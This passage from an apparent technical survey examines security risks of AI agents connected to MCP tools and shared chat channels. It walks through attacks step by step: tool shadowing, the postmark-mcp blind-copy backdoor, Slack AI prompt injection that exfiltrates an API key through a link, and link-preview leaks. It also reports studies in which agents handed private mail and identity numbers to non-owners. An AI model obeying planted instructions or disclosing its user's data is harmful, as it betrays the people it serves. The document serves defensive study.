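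A faulty counting rule can even create an apparent effect by itself, as Ahmed and Abbas found in their experiment on four small models. Attacks seemed to succeed only when the tool text was poisoned, but their grading program partly based its verdict on whether the text was poisoned. If an agent used two tools exactly as the user had asked, the program could label this harmless with clean text and a successful attack with poisoned text. After they removed this information from the grading, 58 supposed attacks turned out to be ordinary completed tasks. Three real transfers of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding remained. Their 10,200 runs also contained only 180 different requests, and the models gave the same answer each time a request was repeated.

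The later study tested all the models on the same scenarios, so anyone choosing a model for the office assistant can use it to compare them. Its percentages do not predict how often a real attack would succeed.

### Who should be responsible

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publishing, and the recipients rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, since an attacker would control any notification. LangChain answered one report by saying that its library is supposed to pass on what a server sends and is the wrong place for validation, and another by saying that the skipped input checks were intended behaviour. Microsoft replied about AutoGen, which is a different project from AG2, the related framework in the test. It said that an attacker must already control the server,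 and that its documentation describes servers as trusted. Haystack's developer, deepset, expects users to vet outside servers like any other outside service, but promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

Microsoft is right about the precondition but treats trust as all or nothing. A company that trusts the vendor to convert documents hasn't agreed to let it decide where the employee's mail goes. Shadowing lets the vendor influence that decision because the model reads all the tool definitions together. The vendor may also have been trustworthy in March and lost control of its server by June.

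The maintainers of the software kit are right that a hostile server won't report its own changes, but reviewing calls is not enough. In the support-channel attack, the host would see an ordinary post in a channel the employee belongs to, and nothing in the call would link it to the converter.

LangChain has a reasonable case against judging the wording of descriptions, because the scanner flagged so many honest ones. That argument doesn't apply to duplicate names, which a library can reject without interpreting any text. Shaikh and Montaruli also want the protocol to label each text as explanation or instruction, but a hostile server could mislabel its text, and the model would still read it.

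Model makers have the most measurable influence, since the attack success rate was 49.7 per cent with one model and 0.4 per cent with another. But no model maker guarantees a particular level of resistance, and an update can change that level. The model also cannot distinguish the definitions the company approved from those it did not.

The host can check this. It can store the approved definitions, track which server supplied each one, and refuse a changed one before the model reads it. A framework that fetches the tool list once per session can't detect changes between sessions unless the program around it keeps the old list. Few hosts seem to do enough checking. Huang and colleagues compared seven hosts, six of them running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that five did not check tool definitions before passing them to the model. They conclude that the choice of host matters more than the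 choice of model. Their results show that hosts differ even when the model stays the same, but the test hardly varied the model, so it can't establish which choice matters more. The later study found very large differences between models.

The host's developer and the company that chooses the host and the servers it connects to should therefore bear most of the responsibility for changed definitions. Honest operators of remote servers still have to protect the accounts they use to publish their definitions.

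## Tools that change behaviour while their description stays the same

Comparing tool definitions with the approved ones catches only changes to the definitions. A tool definition is its author's claim about code that the host may never see. If the converter's vendor rewrites the code but not the definition, the host receives the same name, description and schema as before. A `tools/call` request doesn't identify the version of the code that will run either. In the formula for effective permissions, such a change alters $f$ but not the settings or the tool definitions.

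### One added line in postmark-mcp

In September 2025, npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, carried a package called postmark-mcp. It was a local MCP server that let an agent send mail through Postmark, a service that companies use to send mail from their software. The security firm Koi found that one new line of code in version 1.0.16 blind-copied every outgoing mail to an address at giftshop.club, a domain that seems to have belonged to the package's developer.

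According to Koi, the fifteen earlier versions worked as advertised, and the only change in version 1.0.16 was that the server added a blind copy to outgoing mail. A host that compared tool definitions would therefore have found nothing to flag. A log of the agent's calls would also have shown ordinary mail, because the model wrote a call with a recipient, a subject and a text, and the server added the blind copy afterwards.

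If the office assistant's mail tool had been this package, its approval rule for outside mail would also have failed, because the host can check only the recipients in the call. The assistant would have sent a mail to Dana without an approval prompt, and the server would have copied it to a stranger.

The number of users this affected is uncertain because none of the reports cited here includes a count of actual victims. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20 per cent were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations. It then guessed that each sent 10 to 50 mails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen mails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement, and The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. Some of those downloads were of harmless earlier versions, and one user may have downloaded the tool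 several times.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, eight days before Koi's report. Those dates don't fit well with Koi's account of a tool that users came to trust over months before a malicious version appeared. If those dates are right, the fifteen clean versions were published in two days, and a long version history is poor evidence that a package is safe. The package's name was also misleading, because Postmark had not published any MCP server on npm before the incident and describes the package as an impersonation.

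The developer deleted the package after Koi asked about it, but it stayed on the machines where people had installed it. A user who had locked the version at 1.0.15 would have avoided the change, and anyone who compared the code of the two versions could have found the new line. The office assistant's company can do neither with the converter, because the vendor chooses the version and keeps the code private.

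### One call, two versions of GitHub's server

Updates made without malicious intent can also change what a call does, if the call reaches a different version of the tool from the one described to the model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, call this "schema-epoch drift". A schema epoch ties a tool definition to the code and configuration behind it. Drift occurs when the model writes a call under one epoch and a server runs it under another in which it has a different security effect.

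Kim and Kang's main example is the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. Its `create_repository` tool has an optional field called `private`. Up to version 1.3, leaving this field out created a public repository. A maintainer, SamMorrowDrums (2026), changed the default to private in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, because agents could otherwise publish source code by accident. Version 1.4.0, released on 17 June 2026, included the change. Kim and Kang sent a call containing only a repository name through versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0, and found that the first requested a public repository and the second a private one.

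GitHub updated the field's description to explain that the repository is private by default, so a model that reads the new text is right to leave the field out. But its call may reach a server that still runs 1.3, perhaps because the operator has undone a faulty update or has updated only some of its machines. Private code then becomes public, even though the definition the model read, the call and the user's approval have not changed. Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies of the server behind a program that distributes requests at random. Every call written for the new version that reached an old copy requested a public repository.

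Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud had the same problem with network access. In version 2.0.0-beta.31, a call to create a resource opened it to the public network. Beta.32 introduced a setting that, by default, keeps a resource created with the same call off that network. Kim and Kang confirmed this difference with 30 pairs of requests.

In other cases, even the definitions were identical across versions. In version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases, a certain command could change the database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the command in all five runs. An older version of the reference server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, created a file when it received a crafted argument that the newer version rejects. Both newer versions contain security fixes, so going back to the older one restores the vulnerability without changing the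 definition.

### Calls that wait for approval

The delay between a model writing a tool call and the call running is longest when a person has to approve it. Kim and Kang tested this with their own tool, which had an optional recipient. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, left the recipient out, which at the time meant the call would go to a safe default. While the call was waiting for permission, the server changed the default to a different recipient and sent a notification that its tools had changed. Once permission came, the host ran the call as the model had written it.

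All 12 calls held in this way had the changed effect. The test used one artificial tool and one host, so it shows that this can happen in a real product but not how often it does. It also shows a weakness of approval prompts, since a call that a user has read correctly and approved can still do something else when it runs. Lilienthal and Hong measured gaps between two calls, where an agent can at least check again, whereas this gap falls between the model finishing a single call and that call running.

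Explicitly setting every field that matters for security solves part of the problem. With `private` set to true, both versions of GitHub's server requested a private repository. But this works only if the older version supports the field, and Azure's beta.31 ignored the network setting.

Instructions to the model were not enough to ensure that its calls reached the version of the tool whose definition it had read. In a test where prompts made the model fill in safe values, nine of 16 completed calls still reached a different version. Telling the model to reread the definition did not cause the host to fetch a new tool list in any of eight trials.

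### Binding a call to the version it was written for

Kim and Kang's own solution is formation-consistent dispatch, where "formation" means the moment when the model writes the call. It needs a gateway, a program through which all calls pass on their way to the servers:

1. The gateway issues a signed credential with each tool definition. The credential identifies the exact code and configuration behind the tool.
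2. The host stores both but passes only the definition to the model.
3. When the model writes a call, the host attaches the credential that came with the definition the model read.
4. The gateway sends the call to that version for as long as the version is in service.
5. If the operator has retired that version, the gateway may use one successor, provided the host recorded it when the model wrote the call. Otherwise the gateway refuses, and the model has to write a new call and get any required approval again.

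A successor qualifies only if this particular call would stay within the effects that the original call allowed. A program determines this from the successor's source code, using a profile that a person wrote for the tool. The profile for GitHub's tool, for example, tracks how the `private` field gets from the call to the final request.

Kim and Kang compared this method with three simpler policies. In each test, version 1.4 of GitHub's server was retired while calls were waiting, which left only version 1.3. Three calls set `private` to true, and three left it out:

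| Policy | Calls with the field completed | Calls without the field completed | Public repositories requested | Calls to write and approve again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse the other version for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow the other version for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

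The simplest policy, running a call only on the original version of the tool, was as safe as the more elaborate method. The elaborate method is more convenient because it avoids asking again about calls whose effect has not changed. That may matter for a company whose agents have many calls waiting during an update, but the office assistant could usually just write the call again.

The profiles handled 29 of 32 releases of four products without being changed. The other three releases went to a human reviewer because DBHub's developers had rearranged the relevant code. Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so this share is a poor guide to how well profiles would work for other tools.

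On a single machine, binding a call to its version added about 0.03 milliseconds, and a final check of the running code added another 0.3. With the gateway spread over several machines, a typical call took 10 milliseconds longer. Under a load of 32 simultaneous requests, the system handled 62.7 per cent as many requests as an ordinary encrypted connection. The labour is probably a bigger burden, since someone with access to each tool's source code has to write and review a profile for it.

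The method also relies on an accurate record of which code each server runs. The method protects against botched updates and against an attacker who can redirect calls but can't forge credentials. But a converter vendor that kept this record itself could run new code under an old credential, and the company could then judge the tool only by its behaviour.

### Comparing test calls with recorded answers

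*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a tool's behaviour directly. When a company approves a tool, a program generates up to 512 test calls from the tool's input schema, covering extreme values, every listed option, and optional fields both present and absent. It stores the outputs without details that change every time, such as timestamps and request numbers. Before a later use, it secretly picks some of these calls at random, sends them again and compares the new outputs with the stored ones.

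Each comparison gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). An exact comparison gives only 0 or 1, while a graded one measures how much of the answer differs. If the average score over all test calls is above a threshold, the program rejects the tool.

The method can also pick out the genuine tool among several that share the same description, by choosing the one whose answers are closest to the stored ones. For this case, Chen and colleagues prove how many test calls are enough:

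$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Here $m$ is the number of test calls sent to each candidate and $N$ is the number of candidates, including the genuine tool. The accepted probability of choosing a wrong one is $\delta$. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between a wrong candidate's expected difference from the stored answers and the genuine tool's. (The genuine tool may have a difference above 0 if its answers vary a little by themselves.)

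By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an average over $m$ independent test calls misses its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With $N$ candidates, the probability that at least one average misses by that much is at most $2Ne^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. If every average is off by less than half the margin, the genuine tool must come out closest. Setting $\varepsilon = \gamma/2$ and requiring the bound for $N$ candidates to be at most $\delta$ gives the formula.

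For ten candidates and a 5 per cent chance of error, $2N/\delta$ is 400, and its natural logarithm is about 5.99:

| Margin $\gamma$ | Calculation | Test calls per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 × 5.99 = 47.9 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 200 × 5.99 = 1,198.3 | 1,199 |

A margin one fifth as large requires 25 times as many calls, because the formula squares the margin $\gamma$. Having 100 candidates instead of ten raises the first figure only from 48 to 67 calls per candidate, although the program has to make those calls to each of the 100.

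The result assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that the stored answers come from a time when it behaved as described. It also assumes that the program draws the test calls independently at random from the same set of possible calls that defines $\gamma$, and that one call does not affect the answer to the next. This last assumption rules out tools that keep state between calls.

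The office assistant has only one converter, so the program can only accept or refuse it. With $N = 1$, the same calculation gives 30 test calls for a margin of 0.5 and 738 for a margin of 0.1. If a vendor altered one document in ten, the margin would be about 0.1 under exact comparison. Converting 738 test documents before each use is hardly practical, but the program can stop as soon as the result is clear. In one set of tests with exact comparison, stopping early reduced the number of calls needed to refuse a changed tool from 64 to an average of 12.5.

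### Eleven weeks with fixed versions

A difference from the stored answers does not have to mean that anything is wrong. Chen and colleagues recorded the answers of 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers, fixed the version of each server and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their usual variation:

| Tools | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
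| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation | The recommendations, which differed completely after 55 days | The online service behind the tool, though the exact cause is unknown |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation that fetched a different version of a shared library |

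The researchers found no sign of malice in any of these changes. The servers in the last group kept the same version number, but their developers had allowed a range of versions for one of their libraries, so reinstalling the same server could bring in different code. The documentation tool changed without any reinstallation, because its recommendations come from a service on the internet. A fixed version number covers only the package itself, not the other packages and outside services it may depend on.

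Seven of 59 is not a good estimate for tools in general. The researchers chose well-known servers that needed no login and left out tools that change anything. Of the 35 tools whose answers never varied during the initial recording, ten returned an error on every test call, so the calls barely exercised them.

The census also shows that acting on every difference would be awkward, because some tools' answers should change. A weather tool, for example, should give different answers in August than in June. With exact comparison and at most 32 test calls per tool, the program refused three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one test call each, too few to justify a refusal under the formula.

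### What checking did for an agent

Chen and colleagues tested whether these checks protect an agent, using 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a collection of tasks for agents with real tools. The tasks involved servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced each server with a copy that had identical definitions but returned some wrong values. They counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one value that the genuine server would not have returned.

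| Check before use | Calls that returned a wrong value | Tainted tasks | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Graded comparison, up to 512 test calls per check | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Exact comparison, up to 32 test calls per check | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

Neither kind of check refused a tool when the servers were genuine. Exact comparison did about as well as graded comparison with a fifteenth of the test calls, because these tools give the same answer every time. Graded comparison gives less weight to a change in one field of a long answer, so the margin for detecting it is smaller. It is more useful for tools whose answers vary slightly between calls.

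The success rate on the benchmark's own measure was 100 per cent both with and without the wrong values. A company that only monitored whether the office assistant finished its tasks would not have noticed the errors, even if an employee had relied on a wrong medical calculation.

In the table's last row, all the wrong values that got past the checks came from two tools. One calculates a property of a matrix the user stored earlier. The test calls named matrices that didn't exist, so the genuine tool and the altered one returned the same error. The other converts units in batches, and the program could generate only seven different test calls, none of which triggered the altered behaviour. The margin for both tools was 0, so repeating the same kinds of test call would never have exposed the changes.

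### Changes that leave the answers alone

The changed version of postmark-mcp would have passed such a check, because both versions sent the mail the agent had asked for and the blind copy did not appear in the answer. The converter could likewise keep every contract, or pass it to another company, and still return the same PDF as before. Testing a mail tool also means sending mail, so Chen and colleagues restrict test calls to read-only tools or to isolated copies where a write does no harm.

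An operator can also misbehave only on inputs that a test is unlikely to include. If an altered tool gives the genuine answer for a share $\rho$ of possible inputs, it passes $m$ random test calls with probability

$$\rho^m$$

A tool that behaves normally on 90 per cent of inputs has about a 3 per cent chance of passing 32 test calls. If it behaves normally on 99 per cent of inputs, the chance is 72 per cent. An attacker who only wants to tamper with documents about a planned merger can have the tool behave normally on almost all other inputs.

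This calculation assumes that the attacker decides where to misbehave before seeing the test calls. But the operator of a remote tool receives every test call, and could learn to recognise them if the company keeps drawing from the same 512. The server that Fogel found waited three calls before changing its definitions, and an operator could make a tool's code wait before misbehaving in the same way.

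### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a package with a secret key, which lets a host verify that these exact bytes came from that publisher. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a host can learn from a valid signature about what the code does. They wrote 59 signed tool releases. All of them passed the signature check and did their advertised job, but 52 also contained hidden code that attacked the user's data. After the researchers disguised the code, an automated scan of it flagged one of the 52. A test with three calls and decoy data flagged 28, and missed several releases that stayed inactive at first or waited for a trigger.

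Signing would have protected postmark-mcp users who accepted only packages signed by Postmark, because Postmark had not published postmark-mcp. Users who trusted the package's developer would still have received version 1.0.16, with a valid signature.

Restricting which addresses a tool can contact stops some of the remaining attacks. Aun and colleagues tested MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program from Meta that limits the files and network addresses available to a tool. Its strongest settings blocked every attempt to send data directly to an address not on the allowed list. They did not stop a leak by a tool that uses an allowed outside service to read text from scanned documents. The tool kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and added it to the next invoice it sent to that service. The data leaked in all three trials under each of seven configurations. The researchers don't consider this a bug,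 since MCPGuard-Dynamic controls where a tool sends data but not which data it sends.

Their alternative, germline execution, controls what data the code can access. A clean process loads the tool but never receives user data. For each call, the system makes temporary copies of this process, gives each copy only the data that its destination may receive, and deletes the copies afterwards. The hidden code still runs, but the copy that contacts the text-recognition service never receives the salary sheet.

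The main test consisted of 153 attack runs for each kind of protection:

| Protection | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|
| Signature and fixed publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The above, with limits on files and addresses and labels on the tool's output | 51 (33.3%) |
| The above, with a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

These percentages measure how much protection each layer adds against the same attacks, but not how common such code is, because Aun and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves. Starting a new process for every call removes most of the leaks, because the tool can no longer keep data from earlier calls. It fails when a single call contains both data that the destination is allowed to receive and data that it isn't.

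A call that needed one copy took between 10 and 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97. Someone also has to label the data and decide which destinations may receive which labels. A tool that keeps information in memory between calls loses it unless its developer stores it through the system.

Germline execution would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp. It treats a network address as the destination, and a blind copy only adds a recipient to a request sent to a mail service that is already allowed to receive the text. Koi advised affected users to search their mail logs for copies sent to the attacker's domain. The office assistant's company could go further and have its own mail system reject outside recipients that the employee has not approved, whatever the mail tool requests.

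It has no such option for the converter. The system cannot copy a process on the vendor's computers, and no log on the company's side would show what happens to a contract after it arrives there. Whoever lists the assistant's effective permissions should therefore assume that the vendor can keep and share every document the assistant converts.

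## Chat channels whose members and messages change

The company runs the office assistant's chat tool itself, so no vendor can quietly replace the code. But colleagues start channels, add members and post messages every day, usually without thinking about the assistant, and this changes what the assistant can read through the tool and what effects it can have.

### Writers, channels and readers

These everyday changes affect the assistant in three ways:

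| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New people can write what the assistant reads | A new colleague posts in a channel the assistant reads | One more person can try to give the model instructions |
| The assistant can read more channels | A colleague adds the employee to the merger channel | More private text can get out |
| New people can read what the assistant posts | Another department joins a channel where the assistant posts summaries | The same post reaches more people |

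A guest who joins a channel brings about the first and third changes together. Suppose the employee has the assistant post a summary of the week's project mail in the project channel every Friday, and the consultant from the earlier example has just joined that channel:

1. The assistant reads the channel for open questions. The consultant's messages are now part of the model's input.
2. It reads the week's mail, which includes an internal discussion of what to pay the consultant's firm.
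3. It posts the summary, which needs no approval.
4. The consultant reads what the company is willing to pay.

Nobody attacked the assistant here, though a hostile guest could have posted an instruction for it to read in the first step. The assistant still has nine flows, because it has no new source or route, but the three that end in chat posts can now reach another company. The list of effective permissions should therefore record whether outsiders can read or write in each channel.

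Removing the consultant later would stop them from receiving new posts, but their old messages would normally stay in the channel, and the assistant would keep reading them.

### A public channel with one member

A person may not even have to join the employee's channels to write what an assistant reads. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack from August 2024 on Slack AI, a feature that answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace:

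1. A developer saves an API key, a password for programs, in a private channel.
2. An attacker with an ordinary account in the same workspace creates a public channel and posts an instruction there. Anyone who asks for the key should get an error message with a link to log in again, and the link's address should contain the key.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search covers public channels the developer has never joined, so both messages end up in the model's input.
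4. The model writes the error message. When the developer clicks the link, the attacker's web server receives the key.

The attacker could never open the private channel and was the only member of the public one. Slack AI cited only the developer's own message, so nothing in its answer pointed to the attacker's message.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient because all members of a workspace can search its public channels, and wrote, "This is intended behavior." Slack's reply explained how the attacker's message reached the model, but not why the attacker should be able to obtain a private key. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that the problem could occur only in very limited circumstances, since the attacker needed an account in the workspace, and that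 it had no evidence of unauthorised access. Slack did not explain in this statement what the patch changed.

On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began to use uploaded files and connected drives in its answers. If an employee uploaded a PDF with a hidden instruction, an attacker might not need an account. PromptArmor considered this attack very likely to work, but had done its testing before the change.

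Slack's search interface for outside apps still covers public channels that the user has not joined, according to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*. This is useful for finding information, but it also lets anyone who can post in a public channel write text that another person's assistant may read.

### A reader missing from the member list

When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's software opens the page to show a preview. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that this could leak data through a Slack MCP server that Anthropic had published as an example for developers. In one test, described in Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, the user asked Claude Desktop to analyse a document and post a summary for the team. The document contained an instruction to read the latest message in another channel and include it in a link. Claude posted the link in a private channel,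 and Slack's preview software opened it without anyone clicking, which sent the message to Rehberger's web server.

The server's settings could restrict posting to one private channel, and a user might reasonably turn off approval prompts there. The restriction did not stop data from leaving, because the preview request went to whatever website the link named. If the office assistant's chat service shows link previews, a post in an employee-only channel can also send data out of the company.

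Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, but Rehberger could not tell whether the report was the reason. Anthropic had no plans to fix the server, which was still downloaded more than 14,000 times a week, but it agreed to publication. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities, dates from 2 July. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists all default installations as affected and rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while Rehberger rated it at 7.5.

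Two settings in the code that posts a message turn the previews off. Anyone still running the archived server has to add them by hand, because it won't be updated. Rehberger had already described the general problem and these settings in August 2024, as Willison (2024) noted.

### People who simply ask

Both leaks depended on planted instructions, but a person who can write to an agent may get private data just by asking for it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers interacted with a group of agents for two weeks and tried to break them. Each agent had an owner, a mail account, a connection to the chat service Discord and unrestricted access to a computer's command line.

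A researcher who did not own the agent Ash told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated messages. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it returned the text with the number and bank details included. A third agent refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address while refusing.

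The agents also refused some requests, such as one for their configuration files. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures occur in realistic conditions and did not measure how often. Their agents, which ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had far more freedom than the office assistant. Still, a company that lets a whole channel talk to an agent can't assume the agent will serve only its owner's interests.

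### What agents disclose after a change

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CoSec*, measured failure rates in a simulated setting. Their benchmark has 208 scenarios in which an agent represents one user in several communities, such as a workplace group and a health support group. The agent has to complete a legitimate task without disclosing protected information to the wrong people. In 112 scenarios the communities stay the same. In the other 96, one of the following happens before the part that counts:

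- A member joins or leaves.
- A member's role gains or loses permissions.
- Two communities merge, or one splits.
- Two communities start or stop sharing information.

Every scenario also includes an attack. A participant may falsely claim authorisation, a document may contain an instruction, the agent's memory may hold a false permission, or several harmless-looking steps may together move information where it shouldn't go. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent's output disclosed protected content, so reading a protected file without disclosing its contents doesn't count.

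The researchers tested 13 combinations of host and model, including these six:

| Host | Model | Violations, fixed communities | Violations after a change | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| OpenClaw | MiniMax M2.5 | 40.2% | 64.6% | 97.1% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 80.4% | 85.4% | 91.3% |
| Codex | GPT 5.6 Sol | 51.8% | 29.2% | 98.6% |
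| Hermes | GPT 5.6 Sol | 67.0% | 41.7% | 95.2% |
| Hermes | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 96.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |

In 8 of the 13 combinations, the agents' violation rate was lower for changed boundaries than for fixed ones. However, the two sets contain different scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the change. Violation rates were high in both sets, even though 12 of the 13 combinations completed more than 85 per cent of their legitimate tasks.

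Averaged over all combinations, the violation rate was highest after two communities merged (72.1 per cent), lower after a member joined (66.8 per cent) and lowest after a member was removed (47.1 per cent). Under CoSec's rules, people do not gain a right to previously protected information just because they collaborate more closely. A company that lets new members see a channel's full history would consider some of these disclosures legitimate.

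Chen and colleagues sorted 795 security failures after a change into four kinds. The examples apply them to the office assistant:

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an old workflow | 29.9% | The assistant posts the Friday summary as before, although a guest has joined |
| Assuming too much permission | 25.5% | It treats the consultant's membership as permission to see every project file |
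| Confusing where information came from | 25.2% | It shares restricted text because a familiar colleague supplied it |
| Ignoring a revocation | 19.4% | It still gives project news to someone who has left the project |

The agents in these tests received reliable notices of each change, so they had the relevant facts in their input when they failed. An assistant whose host doesn't report new members may do worse.

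Instructing agents to respect community boundaries helped only in some cases. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, the instruction reduced the overall violation rate from 82.7 to 58.7 per cent on OpenClaw, but the rate on Hermes stayed at 96.2 per cent. Some agents on Hermes refused at first but gave in after repeated requests.

In 192 runs that people also checked, the automatic grader found every violation but wrongly reported a violation in 5.9 per cent of the clean runs, so the measured rates are, if anything, slightly too high. Every scenario was artificial and included an attack, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent leaks something in ordinary use.

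### Whose permissions should apply

Designers can avoid relying on the model's judgement by limiting what it receives. In a shared channel, they first have to choose whose permissions set that limit. Suppose everyone in the project channel could ask the office assistant questions, and the answer to one question was in a file that the employee may open and the consultant may not:

| Whose permissions apply | The employee asks | The consultant asks |
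|---|---|---|
| The person who asks | The assistant answers, and the consultant can read the answer | The assistant can't open the file |
| The assistant's own account, which can open the file | The assistant answers, and the consultant can read the answer | The assistant answers |
| The reader with the fewest permissions | The assistant can't use the file | The assistant can't use the file |

The office assistant follows none of these rules, because it always uses the employee's account. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) relays an example of how this can go wrong. A chief financial officer puts an agent with the officer's own credentials in a Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the pay budget, the agent posts the executives' salaries for everyone in the channel to read.

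#### The requester's permissions

Slack's own interfaces use the permissions of the user who makes the request. Slack launched an MCP server and its Real-time Search interface in February 2026, and states that each action through the server respects the user's access level (Slack, 2026). Under that rule, the analyst in Kolhe's example would have learned nothing by asking. But if the financial officer asked the same question in the channel, everyone there could still read the answer.

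Slack reduces this problem by also taking into account where the user asks, according to its search documentation:

| Where the user asks | What the search covers |
|---|---|
| A public channel | Public channels only |
| A private channel or group conversation | That conversation and public channels |
| A channel shared with another company | That channel only |

Guests aren't allowed to use apps that rely on this interface. The search limits also prevent a user in a public channel from getting an answer from their own private messages, even if everyone present already knows what those messages say. The limits apply only to Slack's search, so they don't stop the agent from opening a confidential file through a different tool before posting in the channel. An assistant that runs outside Slack can search everything its user has agreed to share, because its searches aren't tied to a channel.

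#### The agent's own account

Anthropic chose a different design for Claude Tag, its public beta product for using Claude in Slack. In channels, Claude uses accounts that an administrator has set up for it. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for this. Agents increasingly work long after the person who asked has logged off, and when several people direct an agent together, no single person's permissions are always the right ones.

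Anthropic explains that everyone in a channel gets the same capabilities, so what Claude can do there doesn't depend on who asks. Claude's actions are also easy to audit because they appear under its own accounts. But a member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow it. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary. Adding a person to a channel therefore grants them access to everything connected to it, and the colleague who adds them may not know what that includes. Administrators can limit each channel to what its least privileged member may see, but they have to keep those limits up to date themselves.

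By default, Claude automatically stops answering in a channel as soon as it includes a guest. Anthropic describes two alternative settings. With "Channel only", Claude loses the connections, instructions and memory that come from the rest of the workspace and keeps those attached directly to the channel. A conversation that began before the guest arrived starts over with this reduced access when a workspace member next writes in it. With "Full access", Claude keeps its usual connections. Under either setting, Claude doesn't search the workspace or read other channels while a guest is present.

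If the office assistant worked like this, the consultant's arrival would have stopped the Friday summary by default. Even with "Channel only", a guest can ask Claude to use any connection attached directly to the channel, and can read or change the notes Claude keeps there. Someone should check those notes and connections before the first guest arrives.

The notes have a similar problem when a channel changes from public to private. Notes about the channel stay with it, but anything Claude saved for the whole workspace while the channel was public remains available in other channels until someone deletes it.

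Anthropic has also changed the design since its launch. In June 2026, it argued that a shared channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents", because Claude used no personal credentials there. Claude can now use a person's own connections for their requests in a channel, after asking for permission. The user can choose to review every result before Claude posts it. Otherwise, Claude holds back only what an automatic check flags as sensitive, and Anthropic warns that this check doesn't account for whether others in the channel have the same access. An organisation can't turn off the whole feature, but it can remove individual connections and, on the Enterprise plan, require a review of every result. A company that approved Claude Tag in June because of the original argument would need to reassess it.

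#### The least privileged reader's permissions

The third design takes the readers as its starting point. Kolhe proposes that an agent should retrieve only what everyone who will see the answer may read:

$$D = \bigcap_{u \in V} P(u)$$

Here $V$ is the set of people who can see the answer, $P(u)$ is the set of documents that person $u$ may read, and $D$ is the set of documents the agent may use. A new reader can make $D$ smaller but never larger. Suppose the employees in the project channel may all open the same 40 files, and the consultant may open only three of them. The assistant can use all 40 files until the consultant joins, and then only those three.

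*Authorization Before Context* applies a similar rule to an agent's memory. As *Authorization Before Context* (2026) defines it, each stored fact carries a label with its audience $A$, the people present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the fact only if all current viewers belonged to that audience:

$$V \subseteq A$$

In a private chat with Bob, the system can use facts from a group chat that included him, but it can't use facts from the private chat in the group. If the system can't identify who is present, it uses only public facts.

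Both rules apply before the model reads anything. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) argues that filtering the answer comes too late, because the model has already read the forbidden fact, and that an acceptable answer doesn't prove the model never read such a fact. Giving each user a separate memory would also prevent leaks, but Bob could then no longer ask the agent about something he heard in the group.

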